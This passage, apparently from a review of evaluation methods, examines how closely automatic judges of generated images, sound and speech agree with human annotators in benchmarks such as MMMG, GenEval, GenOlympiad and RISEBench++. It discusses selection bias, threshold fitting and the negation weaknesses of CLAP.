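Differences on single tasks are rather uncertain. Most of the task figures are multiples of 1/80 or 1/40, which suggests that each rests on 40 to 80 images. If the counting task used 80, Gemini matched the annotators on 77 and GPT-4o on 70. Agreement on counting also evidently depends a good deal on the pictures. The benchmark used the same counting question in another task, where the generator has to report how many objects its own picture contains. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was 97.5% on that task, compared with 87.5% on the first, while Qwen2.5-VL's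 fell from 90.0% to 52.5%, with a correlation of almost zero.

On a few tasks, a judge matched the final label more often than the annotators agreed with each other. Gemini 2.5 matched the label on 97.5% of images with a replaced object, while the two annotators agreed on 92.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the final label includes a third person's vote whenever the first two disagree. Under the same assumption of independent errors, a new annotator would match that label about 96% of the time. If the task has 40 images, Gemini's lead over that annotator is less than one image.

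Of the 30 tasks, 17 have outputs that mix images with text. On the 13 tasks with images alone, GPT-4o's agreement averages 91.9%. The developers report 93.5% for these 13 tasks, but they use whichever judge agreed best with the annotators on each task. The benchmark's headline figure of 94.4%, which includes audio, also uses the best method for each task. Choosing the judge with the same labels used to measure its agreement makes both figures somewhat optimistic, especially with so few images per task.

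### What MMMG left out

A more important choice came earlier, when the developers decided which tasks to include. They list 23 tasks that they considered and dropped. Five of these were rare in practice or beyond what any generator could do. They dropped the other 18 because they found no reliable way to grade them. On the image side, these include:

- drawing a table or a histogram from given data
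- painting in the Impressionist style
- taking a zoomed-out photo from below
- making the weather in a picture sunny
- showing what happens after a given scene

The developers were just as selective with individual instructions. They kept only about 10% of the candidates and avoided numbers above ten in the counting tasks. MMMG's agreement rates therefore come from questions that people chose partly because judges can answer them.

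The benchmark doesn't report agreement for the tasks it dropped, so it is hard to know how much dropping them raises the average. Seven of the 18 ungradable tasks involve images and no sound. If GPT-4o had matched the annotators on 75% of items in those seven, its average would have been 90.0% instead of 93.5%. For any one of the missing tasks, the 93.5% could overstate agreement by much more than 3.5 points, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4o can do a specific task such as recognizing an Impressionist painting.

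The developers defend the benchmark by arguing that a task can be hard to carry out and still easy to check. Most people can't draw a convincing bicycle, but they can tell whether a picture shows one. The results support this, since the questions that remained were still hard for the generators. GPT Image, the best generator tested, scored 70.7% on the image tasks and only 16.3% on one of them that required common sense about objects.

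That is a good reason to use such questions to compare generators, since unreliable grades aren't useful. But it doesn't mean the agreement rate holds for other questions, and the developers don't claim that it does. They acknowledge that gaps in the benchmark may bias its rankings and say they want to add tasks as better judges appear.

### GenEval and its object detector

MMMG compares its agreement rate with the 83% reported in *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) and describes its own as 12.7% higher. *GENEVAL* uses an object detector instead of a VLM. Its prompts fill simple templates with 80 common kinds of object, as in "a photo of a red bicycle". The detector draws a box and an outline around everything it recognizes, and a program checks the boxes against the prompt. For colors, the program crops the picture to the object, paints the background gray and uses CLIP to choose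 among ten colors.

Ghosh and colleagues had five crowd workers describe each of 1,200 images. The workers listed what they saw, then reported the number, colors and relative position of the objects in the prompt. The image generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL each produced a third of the images, and the rest were existing pictures from the web that seemed to fit the prompts. The table compares the workers' verdicts with those of GenEval and of CLIPScore, whose threshold was tuned separately for each task.

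| Task | GenEval | CLIPScore | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Two objects | 79.9% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Counting from two to four | 82.3% | 73.4% | 90.1% |
| Color of one object | 80.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
| Relative position | 82.3% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Colors of two objects | 79.9% | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| All images | 83.4% | 79.8% | 87.8% |

CLIPScore did slightly better than GenEval on tasks that only require recognizing the right things, and clearly worse on counting, position and matching colors to objects. This fits the weaknesses of single embeddings described earlier. The high agreement figures for single objects mean little, because almost every image was correct and GenEval's kappa on that task was about 0.

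On relative position, GenEval agreed with the workers more often than the workers agreed with one another. People can disagree about whether one object is to the left of another when the two overlap. GenEval always requires the centers to be more than a tenth of the objects' combined width apart, a distance Ghosh and colleagues chose because it agreed best with the annotations. They also raised the detector's confidence threshold for counting an object, which increased kappa on the counting task from 0.37 to 0.65. Both settings held up on annotations that were not used to choose them.

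All five workers gave the same verdict on 860 of the images, and GenEval matched 91% of those verdicts. The other 9%, about 77 images, are probably errors by the detector or the color check. Typical causes were objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art, which was rare in the detector's training data. On the 340 images on which the workers disagreed, GenEval's agreement rate was only about 64%, as calculated from the published figures.

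GenEval's detector agreed with annotators 83% of the time and GPT-4o in MMMG 93.5%, but the two studies used different images, questions and annotators, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o is the better judge. Pairs of GenEval's crowd workers agreed with each other 87.8% of the time, and pairs of MMMG's graduate students 98.0%. Each judge's agreement with annotators was therefore about 4.5 points lower than the annotators' agreement with each other. Some of the improvement from 83% to 93.5% must come from clearer questions and images. Finding out how much comes from better judging would require running both judges on the same images.

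### Drawing the evidence on the image

MMMG avoided large counts because judges get them wrong. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, included them and changed how the judge answers. Their benchmark from October 2026 has 801 prompts designed to defeat the best generators. One of them asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. A VLM that has to answer a question like this in one go will often be wrong, so the benchmark breaks the work into smaller steps:

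1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers a few easy questions, such as whether the top faces of the dice are visible. If the image fails any of them, it scores zero.
2. The evaluation software draws a box around each die.
3. The judge checks whether each box really marks a die. If not, the software draws the boxes again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. An ordinary program counts the boxes, adds up the numbers on the dice and compares the results with 23 and 131.

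The marks vary with the prompt. If the prompt asks for a compass needle pointing at the setting sun, the software extends the needle with a line and outlines the sun, and the program checks whether the line meets the sun. Hu and colleagues call this evidence grounding, and 557 of their 801 tasks depend on it.

The method was tested on 365 questions answered by 41 people recruited through the website Prolific. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer went through the same final program as the judge's answer. The automatic verdict matched the human one on 348 questions, or 95.3%. Agreement was 94.7% on easy questions and 95.7% on hard ones.

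Of the 117 hard questions that need grounding, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 80 (68.4%) when it answered directly and on 107 (91.5%) when the evidence was drawn on the image. The model and the questions were the same, so the 23-point gain comes from the procedure. If these 117 questions are among the 234 hard ones, as seems likely from the counts, the pipeline matched the human majority on all of the other 117.

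Hu and colleagues also report how the errors were distributed:

| | Judge passes the image | Judge fails the image |
|---|---|---|
| People pass it | 174 | 13 |
| People fail it | 4 | 174 |

Passes and failures are almost equally common here, so the high agreement doesn't come from one answer dominating. Kappa is 0.91. The judge is stricter than people. It rejected 7% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 2% of the answers that people rejected.

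These results leave out the images on which grounding failed. When the software can't place its marks correctly, because objects overlap or are too small, the benchmark withholds the task. The table has no category for withheld tasks, so the 95.3% seems to apply only to images that the method could grade. Withholding a doubtful grade is sensible, but weaker generators had more of their images excluded. Across 25 models, the correlation between the rate of failed grounding and the benchmark score was −0.92. The method also needs many VLM calls, an average of 59.5 per image.

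Hu and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Any two of the three judges agreed on at least 96.7% of the 365 questions. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of judge hardly matters. That seems right for these questions, but agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are correct. If each judge matched people about 95% of the time and their errors were independent, two judges would agree on only about 91% of questions. Because they agree more often than that, they probably make many of the same errors, or share correct answers where the human majority was wrong. All three also use the same final program, which could explain some of the extra agreement.

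### Questions from real prompts

MMMG and GenOlympiad use prompts written with checking in mind. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses prompts that people had typed into a public website for comparing image generators. Ban, Xie and colleagues took 100 of these, generated one picture for each with the older model SD3-Medium, and had a language model split the prompts into 1,810 yes-or-no questions. A human annotator answered all of them. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer on 93.0% of the questions, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 91.9%.

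These rates are close to those in MMMG even though nobody chose the prompts for being easy to check, which suggests that agreement above 90% doesn't require careful selection. The high agreement may also come from splitting the prompts, since a long prompt contains many simple details, such as whether there is a hat, along with the difficult ones. Because there was only one annotator, we can't compare these rates with agreement between humans, and some of the 7% disagreement could be that person's mistakes.

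Ban and colleagues also compared having a judge answer the whole list of questions in one reply with having it answer each question separately. The two methods gave the same answer 93.8% of the time on average. Switching methods therefore changed about 6% of answers, which is about how often the best judge disagreed with the annotator.

Agreement on individual questions also differs from agreement on whole images. If each image has about 18 questions and errors are independent, a judge that matches a person on 93% of questions would match all of the person's answers for only 27% of images. This matters a great deal if an image has to pass every question, but little if the score is the share of questions passed, because errors in both directions then partly cancel.

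Ban and colleagues found that scores also vary with the questions. When a different language model split the prompts of their main benchmark, every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. A judge could therefore agree with people on every question and still produce different scores depending on which model split the prompts.

### Judges with an answer key

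Agreement tends to be highest when the judge can compare the output with a correct example. *BabyVision* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, has generators draw their solution on the original picture, for instance by tracing a route through a maze. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is given the puzzle, a solution drawn by a person and the generator's attempt, and decides whether the attempt matches the person's solution. Annotators with doctoral-level training graded all 280 outputs of one generator, and the judge agreed with them on 269, or 96.1%.

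*Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar check on 100 images in which a particular person or thing had to appear. The judge and the annotators agreed 98.0% of the time on whether the picture showed the right one, and 94.5% of the time on whether it met the other, more detailed requirements. With samples this small, a difference of a few points between the studies means little. Still, an answer key makes grading much easier, since the judge no longer has to solve the maze or know what the person looks like.

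### Closed questions that need interpretation

Annotators can disagree even when they choose from a fixed set of answers. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied pictures that show something the prompt mentions but doesn't ask for. For the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", one generator drew an ordinary coach with a tiger on the team's emblem. The picture looks normal, but the tiger is probably there only because the prompt contained the word. Annotators chose from five labels: the object spoiled the scene, slipped in unobtrusively, appeared in an acceptable way or was absent, or the image was broken.

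Two people labeled each picture, and each could give two labels in borderline cases. Their answers still had no label in common for 588 of 2,841 pictures (21%), and kappa between them was 0.68. The difficulty lies in interpreting the pictures, since the objects in them are easy to recognize.

Huang and colleagues had tens of thousands of pictures, too many for people to grade, so they used Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than GPT-4o. On a human-labeled test set, its kappa with those labels was 0.70.

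The judge's kappa of 0.70 is slightly higher than the annotators' 0.68, but it measures agreement on an easier task. It covers only the yes-or-no question of whether the object appeared in a way the prompt didn't call for, while the annotators' kappa covers the full set of labels. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a kappa of 0.70 means agreement on 85% of pictures. That is well below the 95.3% in GenOlympiad, where an older and cheaper judge only had to determine what was in the image.

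## Yes-or-no checks of sound, music and speech

People answer yes-or-no questions about sound almost as consistently as questions about images. In MMMG, two annotators agreed on 95.6% of their answers about generated sound and music, and the best automatic judge matched the final human label 92.3% of the time. That judge applies a yes-or-no threshold to a CLAPScore measured against real recordings, whereas the best judges for images were vision-language models.

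### From a similarity score to a verdict

Suppose a prompt asks for a clip that ends with a dog barking. The benchmark grades the result as follows:

1. A program cuts out the last four seconds. If the prompt puts the sound elsewhere, the program cuts out that part of the clip. If the prompt asks for two sounds separated by silence, it splits the clip at the silences and checks each piece.
2. The program uses LAION-CLAP to compute the similarity between the excerpt and each of a set of real recordings of barking dogs. The recordings come from ESC-50, a collection with 50 kinds of everyday sound. For music, the program uses OpenMIC-2018, which covers 20 instruments, and GTZAN, a collection sorted by genre.
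3. It averages the ten highest similarities.
4. The clip passes if the average is above a threshold. In the first version of the paper, the threshold was 0.68 for ESC-50 and 0.62 for OpenMIC-2018.

Only the ten closest recordings count, so a generated recording of a terrier can pass without sounding like every dog in the collection. Its ten highest similarities might average 0.74, which is a pass, even if its average across all the dogs is only 0.60.

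The developers compared this method with two others. One is a CLAPScore that measures similarity to the reference recordings' captions instead of the recordings. The other gives the clip to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 that accepts audio, and asks it a question.

Annotators listened to each clip and answered whether it was "about" the requested sound. They were to say yes only if this was the main sound and had no distortion. For music, they chose the dominant instrument or genre from a list. A similarity score cannot account for these instructions, so some of its disagreements with people may come from the wording of the question.

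### How the three methods compared

The table shows how often each method matched the final human label.

| Task | Similarity to recordings | Similarity to text | Gemini 2.5 | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound at the beginning or end | 92.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 96.7% |
| Sound at a given point | 85.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 92.5% |
| Sound that answers a question | 94.4% | 86.1% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
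| Two sounds separated by silence | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Music with a given instrument | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Music without a given instrument | 89.3% | 32.5% | 82.5% | 92.9% |
| Music in a given genre | 90.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 92.9% |
| Average | 92.3% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 95.6% |
| Average Pearson correlation | 0.821 | 0.607 | 0.452 | 0.882 |

According to the paper's prose, the text version had the best audio result, but the table and its caption show that the version with recordings did. The reported averages for the annotators are also slightly off, since the rows average 95.2% and 0.868.

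If annotators make independent errors, a new annotator would differ from the final label on about 2.4% of clips. The best judge differed on 7.7%, about three times as many. It did worst when the sound had to occur at a given point in the clip. According to the developers' error analysis, CLAP tends to miss a brief bark or sneeze, or a siren in loud traffic, because it compares the whole excerpt with the references. The developers suggest locating the sound first and comparing only that part.

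Other errors came from clips that were pure noise or badly distorted, and from good clips that were unlike the references. For example, the judge rejected a quiet drum piece because all the drum recordings it was compared with sounded metallic. Based on its percentages, this analysis probably covers only about 15 errors, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common each one is.

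The high agreement on silence is less impressive than it looks. Generators averaged only 4.8% on this task, so most clips probably failed when the program checked for silence, before any similarity score mattered. That would also explain why both versions of CLAPScore got the same result.

Gemini's figures on the sound tasks are poor, and in one task it appears to have accepted too many clips. In that task, shown in the third row of the table, the generator has to work out which sound answers a question. There are 18 prompts and therefore 36 graded clips. The published agreement rates and correlations for all three judges are consistent with people having accepted 7 of the 36. In that case, Gemini accepted all 7, but also 13 of the 29 clips that people rejected. Rejecting every clip would have given 81% agreement, compared with Gemini's 64%.

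Gemini was therefore far too lenient on this task. One possible reason is that annotators had to reject distorted sounds, while a model may still recognize a distorted cat sound as a cat and answer yes. These results are also specific to a Gemini model that is now several generations old.

### Music without an instrument

The text version's worst result by far is 32.5%, on music that must leave out an instrument. This task accounts for more than half of the gap between it and the version with recordings. Without the task, the text version would average 86.7% and the version with recordings 92.7%.

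The 32.5% means that the judge matched people on 13 of 40 clips. Together with the correlation of 0.189, it implies that all 27 errors went in the same direction. Since generators usually fail this task, people probably accepted five or eight of the clips, and the judge accepted those plus 27 more. It would then have passed most of the clips in which the forbidden instrument was dominant.

The 89.3% for the version with recordings seems to come from 28 clips instead of 40, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even if that version had been wrong about the other 12, it would have matched people on 62.5% of the 40. A fairer criticism is that high agreement is easy to reach on this task, because a judge that rejected all 40 clips would have matched people on 80% or 88% of them. The correlation of 0.663 is therefore a better guide than the 89.3%.

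Negation is the probable cause of the text version's failure. As described earlier, a CLAP text embedding barely changes when a description denies a sound instead of mentioning it. Kuan and Lee also tested how this affects the choice between two clips. They mixed sounds from ESC-50 into 1,000 pairs of clips that differed in only one respect. One clip contained an extra sound Y, and the other had a filler sound of similar loudness in its place. For a description *q*, they measured

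$$m(q) = s(q, \text{clip with Y}) - s(q, \text{clip without Y})$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity. A description that ends "with Y" should make *m* positive, and one that ends "with no Y" should make it negative. Averaged over five versions of LAION-CLAP, *m* was 0.072 for "with Y" and 0.018 for "with no Y". Adding "no" weakened the preference for the wrong clip to a quarter of its size but didn't reverse it. A judge that passes clips for being similar to "music with no piano" would therefore tend to favor piano music.

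Models trained only on music have the same weakness. In *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music*, Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2026) trained a CLAP model from scratch on captioned songs and had it choose between a song's real caption, such as "A rock tune with guitar and bass", and a version that denied every element of it. The model did no better than chance. They trace this to the training captions, most of which were generated by software from lists of tags. These tags name the instruments in a song but almost never the ones that are missing.

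Vasilakis and colleagues tried to repair the model by adding a penalty to the training loss for placing a caption close to its negated version:

$$L = L_{\text{CLAP}} + k\left(1 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos(e_i, \bar{e}_i)\right)$$

Here *e* is the embedding of a caption, *ē* is the embedding of its negated version, *B* is the number of captions in the batch and *k* is the weight of the penalty. The retrained model ranked real captions above negated ones, but it couldn't distinguish a caption with half its elements negated from one with all of them negated. It may have learned only to score any caption with a negation lower, which wouldn't help with a prompt for "rock without drums", where the negation is correct. Adding true negations to the training captions, such as "no drums" for a song without drums, helped only somewhat, and the model then ranked the half-negated caption above the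 fully negated one about 60% of the time.

Keeping the negation out of the comparison is much easier. The judge can measure how much a clip resembles piano music and pass it if the similarity is low. The version with recordings must work roughly this way, since no recording can represent "no piano".

*MMMG* doesn't specify which text the other version used for this task. If the text was just the instrument's name, negation can't be the explanation. But the text version recognized requested instruments correctly in 96.7% of clips, so missing most of the forbidden ones would be odd.

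### What fitting the threshold does to agreement

The developers chose a separate threshold for each reference collection to maximize agreement with human judgments. They don't mention using separate labels to choose the thresholds, so they apparently chose them with the same labels they used to measure agreement, which makes the judge look better than it is.

Suppose a judge scores 40 clips. Thirty are clear cases that any sensible threshold grades correctly. The other ten have borderline scores unrelated to the human answer, which is equally likely to be yes or no. A threshold fixed in advance will get five of those ten right on average, so agreement is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. If a researcher tries all 11 positions for the threshold among the ten scores and keeps the best, the average rises to 7.1 right and agreement to 92.7%. The judge hasn't improved, though, and on new clips agreement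 would fall back to 87.5%.

The effect shrinks as the number of clips grows. A single ESC-50 threshold covers all four sound tasks, which have about 156 clips in total. With the same share of borderline cases, the gain on those tasks would be 2.9 points instead of 5.2. The genre task is more susceptible because its threshold apparently covers only its own 40 clips.

Medical researchers have measured the same effect in screening questionnaires. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* compared cutoffs fitted to small samples with a cutoff from a large database. The fitted cutoffs overstated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire detects by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000.

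Threshold fitting probably inflated MMMG's agreement by a few points at most. The developers clearly didn't fit a threshold to each task separately, because a threshold that rejected every clip would have raised the text version's agreement from 32.5% to at least 80%. Fitting also can't explain the 15-point lead over Gemini, which had no threshold to tune. The developers could still check this by choosing thresholds on half of the labels and measuring agreement on the other half. GenEval's developers made a similar check for their object detector.

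A more serious limit is that every target sound belongs to one of the 50 categories in ESC-50, and every target instrument to one of the 20 in OpenMIC-2018. The developers chose these categories so that reference recordings would always be available. The 92.3% agreement therefore applies only to sounds in these collections, such as barking dogs and pianos. For others, such as a theremin or a squeaky escalator, somebody would first have to collect recordings, and the agreement might be quite different. The developers acknowledge that their method is hard to extend to such sounds.

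### Speech

Speech questions need different judges because they are about the speaker. To check whether two recordings have the same voice, the benchmark compares their embeddings from WavLM, a speech model, and counts a similarity above 0.86 as a match. A classifier built on Wav2Vec, another speech model, labels the voice as male or female.

| Task | Judge | Agreement with people | Two annotators |
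|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a given voice | WavLM | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Conversation with a set order of speakers | WavLM | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Gender of an English speaker | Wav2Vec | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gender of a Chinese speaker | Wav2Vec | 96.6% | 92.5% |

Speaker matching averages 86.3% and gender classification 95.7%. Only gender classification keeps up with the annotators, which the paper's single figure for them, 93.1%, doesn't show. On the two matching tasks, WavLM falls about 6 points short of the agreement between annotators.

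The developers trace most of WavLM's errors to its training on real human voices. In 57% of the errors they examined, the speech sounded so synthetic that even people struggled to tell whether the speaker was the same. Another 21% involved noise or distortion, and the remaining 21% had scores close to the threshold. This is a general problem for judges of generated audio, because the underlying models were mostly trained on recordings of real sounds, which don't contain the artifacts that generators produce.

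In four more speech tasks, Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes the clip and a program then checks the words. The developers didn't compare Whisper's transcripts with human ones because they regard it as an established standard. That is reasonable for clear speech, but the agreement rates don't account for any transcription errors on distorted speech.

### Sounds that nobody could grade reliably

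Of the 18 tasks that the developers dropped for lack of a reliable judge, 11 involve sound. They cover:

- the number, order and duration of sounds, such as exactly three door knocks, a can opening before a sip, or a car horn lasting three seconds
- the emotion, accent, word stress or background noise of speech
- the mood of a piece of music
- lyrics, changes to lyrics, and the kind of singer

The benchmark has human comparisons for 11 audio tasks and dropped another 11. Many of the dropped tasks are things users would ordinarily ask for. For example, a film editor may well need the sound of a can opening before the sound of someone drinking from it.

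Only one task still tests order, and it asks for two sounds separated by silence. A program can cut the clip at the silence, so CLAP only has to identify one sound at a time. This makes grading reliable, but it also requires the generator to leave a gap. A generator could put two sounds in the right order and still fail because they overlap.

### Closed questions for audio-language models

Newer audio-language models can do some of this work, although the evidence on how well they agree with people is mixed. Kuan and Lee needed a list of sounds absent from real recordings, so they had a language model propose plausible sounds and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B whether each was present. A human annotator checked 460 sounds that the model had judged absent and agreed on 445 (96.7%).

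That figure covers only the model's "absent" answers, so it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly reported a sound as present, which was Gemini's main error in the example above. The recordings' captions also didn't mention the proposed sounds, so most were probably absent, and a model that always answered "absent" might have scored nearly as well.

The same model did much worse on generated audio when the question covered a whole prompt. In *AQAScore*, Kuan and colleagues used the model's probability of "Yes" as a score and compared it with human verdicts from Baton, a collection of generated clips that people had accepted or rejected. They report the AUC, the probability that an accepted clip scores higher than a rejected one, which doesn't require fitting a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

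| Judge | Prompts with two sounds | Prompts with three sounds |
|---|---|---|
| AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| AQAScore with four other models | 0.57 to 0.68 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| CLAPScore, five versions | 0.53 to 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Asking the same five models for a written verdict | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An AUC of exactly 0.50 for every model suggests that the written verdicts were nearly the same for all clips. The models' probabilities for each answer evidently contained some information that the written verdicts lost.

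Even the best result, an AUC of 0.69, is weak. It allows at most about 64% agreement if accepted and rejected clips are equally common and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread. The Baton prompts combine several sounds, and the judge had no reference recordings. Part of the shortfall may also come from the labels, since it is unclear how often a second group of people would have accepted the same clips.

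Audio-language models are clearly better than CLAP at judging the order of sounds, which MMMG had to leave out. Kuan and colleagues tested this with the *CompA* pairs, in which two clips contain the same sounds in a different order. A judge succeeds only if it picks the right caption for both clips and the right clip for both captions, which random scores would achieve one time in six. AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B succeeded on 45.75% of the items, compared with 1.75% to 4.5% for the five standard versions of CLAP. CLAP falls below chance because it gives both captions almost the same embedding, so whichever clip is closer to one caption is usually closer to the other too.

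## Numerical ratings of images

Two annotators can agree that a face looks slightly waxy and still rate the image 3 and 4 because one is stricter. This does little harm when the same people rate every image, since a strict annotator lowers all the averages equally. When different people rate different images, an image may score lower only because a strict annotator rated it. Automatic judges can also be strict or lenient, and they often give most images one of just one or two scores, so good and excellent images get the same rating. For qualities such as mood or composition, there is also no correct rating to check scores against.

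For the better judges of 2025 and 2026, Spearman correlations with human ratings run from about 0.4 to 0.85, and much of that range appears within a single study.

### Following the instruction and looking right

RISEBench++, a benchmark from October 2026, tests image editors on instructions that take some thought, such as moving a clock forward by an hour. In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each edited image receives three ratings from 1 to 5. Instruction reasoning measures whether the edit did what the instruction called for, appearance consistency whether everything else stayed the same, and visual plausibility whether the edited part is free of blur, distortion and similar defects.

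The test of possible judges used 100 cases, each edited once by a strong editor, Nano Banana Pro, and once by a weaker one, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Four annotators scored all 200 images with the same rubric as the judges. The table shows each judge's Spearman correlation with the annotators' average score, followed by its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance from that score in points.

| Judge | Instruction reasoning | Appearance consistency | Visual plausibility |
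|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 (0.88) | 0.51 (0.62) | 0.35 (0.35) |
| GPT-5 | 0.74 (0.73) | 0.59 (0.66) | 0.27 (0.53) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.71 (0.71) | 0.47 (0.76) | 0.41 (0.27) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.84 (0.48) | 0.61 (0.58) | 0.37 (0.39) |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.81 (0.64) | 0.61 (0.88) | 0.39 (0.52) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.64 (0.85) | 0.56 (0.60) | 0.40 (0.28) |

Gemini-3-Flash reaches 0.84 on instruction reasoning, while no judge exceeds 0.41 on visual plausibility. Newer models are not clearly better on plausibility. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on instruction reasoning and slightly lower on plausibility, though with 200 images the plausibility difference could be due to chance.

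It would be easy to conclude that judges can check an edit but can't see whether it looks right. However, the annotators' own scores were spread very differently. Pooling the published figures for the six types of task gives:

| Human score | Instruction reasoning | Appearance consistency | Visual plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10.5% | 3% |
| 2 to 4 | 15.5% | 27% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 62.5% | 91.5% |

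Instruction reasoning is almost a yes-or-no question, since 85% of the images got either a 1 or a 5. On plausibility, only 17 of the 200 images got less than a 5. (The 40 images from logic tasks all count as 5s, apparently because the benchmark doesn't grade their plausibility. Without them, the share of 5s is still 89%.)

The correlation between a judge's scores and human scores falls when almost all the human scores are the same, even if the judge is just as good. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 92% of flawed images and 92% of unflawed ones. If half of the images are flawed, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.84 with the human ones. If 17 out of 200 are flawed, the correlation is only 0.65, because the judge finds about 16 of the flawed images but also wrongly flags about 15 unflawed ones.

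On this rough calculation, the narrow range of scores explains a little under half of the drop from 0.84 to 0.41. To explain the rest, the judge's accuracy would have to fall from 92% to about 81%, or the human labels would have to be less reliable. The paper's account of the human study gives no figure for how closely the four annotators agreed. By the reliability formula given earlier, a judge with a correlation of 0.41 is as good as a fifth annotator if pairs of annotators correlate at about 0.28. For the correlation of 0.84 on instructions, pairs of annotators would have to correlate at 0.76. Both values seem possible, so the best judge of plausibility might be close to human level or well below it.

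The judges also had more help when grading how well the editors followed instructions. For each case, they received either a description or a picture of the correct result, but they had no such reference for plausibility. The two editors also differ much more in following instructions than in visual quality. On the whole benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash gave them average instruction scores of 70 and 36 out of 100, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gave them plausibility scores of 97 and 91. Merely recognizing the weaker editor's work would therefore partly account for a judge's good correlation on instructions, but not on plausibility.

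MAE doesn't solve the problem of the narrow range. A program that gave every image a 5 for plausibility couldn't tell good images from bad ones, but its MAE would be about as good as the best judge's 0.27. It would be roughly 0.2, or somewhat more if averages such as 4.75 were rounded up to 5 in the published scores. Yang and colleagues expect plausibility scores to distinguish less and less between editors as the editors improve.

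### Too many fours and fives

Most of the edits in RISEBench++ did look fine to people, but judges also give mostly high scores when people don't. *AtelierEval* (May 2026) measures how well people and language models write prompts for image generators, so its judge must grade both the prompt and the image. The paper tests this judge on 360 pairs of prompts and images. Three experts rated each pair from 1 to 5 on several qualities, which for images are mood, composition, color and lighting, and technical flawlessness.

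Neighboring scores in the rubric can differ only slightly. For technical flawlessness, a 4 means that any imperfections are negligible and hard to spot, and a 5 means that none are visible. A judge that overlooks a small flaw will give a 5 where an expert gives a 4.

The benchmark compared plain judges, which received only the task and the rubric, with judges that also received three examples scored by experts. Within-1 accuracy (W1-A) is the share of a judge's scores that fall within one point of the experts' average.

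| Judge | MAE, plain | MAE, with examples | W1-A, plain | W1-A, with examples | Spearman, plain | Spearman, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Human, leave-one-out | 0.29 | | 0.97 | | 0.83 | |

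All the plain judges inflated many scores to a 4 or 5, which made it hard to tell good work from perfect work. GPT-5.4 was more lenient, while Gemini spread its scores more evenly. About a third of the plain judges' scores were more than a point away from the experts' average.

On yes-or-no checks of the images, such as whether a comic strip has the right number of panels, GPT-5.4 matched the experts 93.4% of the time without any examples. Misreading the images therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason its numerical ratings differed from the experts'. The model evidently recognized most of what the images showed but couldn't predict what score the experts would give them.

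The examples supply that knowledge. For each prompt or image, the software searches a collection of expert-scored items, picks the three most similar ones, and adds them to the judge's instructions along with their scores and a short reason for each score. A separate experiment with GPT-5.2 shows how much the choice of examples matters:

| Examples given to GPT-5.2 | MAE | W1-A | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
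| None | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Three at random | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| The same three every time, chosen for variety | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| The three most similar | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The examples raised the Spearman correlation by 0.23, so they must have helped the judge separate items that it had scored alike or in the wrong order. If they had only corrected a constant overestimate, the MAE would have fallen but the correlation would not have changed. One similar example was not enough (correlation 0.63), two produced most of the gain (0.76), and a fourth added nothing.

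If a researcher had to build such a judge from scratch, I would expect a smaller gain on new material, because the examples cover the same 360 tasks as the test.

The software may therefore find an expert's score for another attempt at the same task. However, the experts who scored the examples did not score the test items, so the judge wasn't simply copying the experts it was compared with.

The best judge's 0.81 is close to the human 0.83, but the two figures measure agreement with slightly different averages. The judge was compared with the average of all three experts. If the leave-one-out figure compares each expert with the average of the other two, a fourth expert would correlate at about 0.85 with the average of all three, which is still close to the judge's 0.81. All of these figures combine ratings of prompts with ratings of images, so 0.81 may overstate or understate agreement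 on images alone.

The human row shows that agreement on visual quality need not be low. Trained experts with a written definition for every score can agree closely on qualities such as composition and mood, at least when the material includes work by both novices and skilled users.

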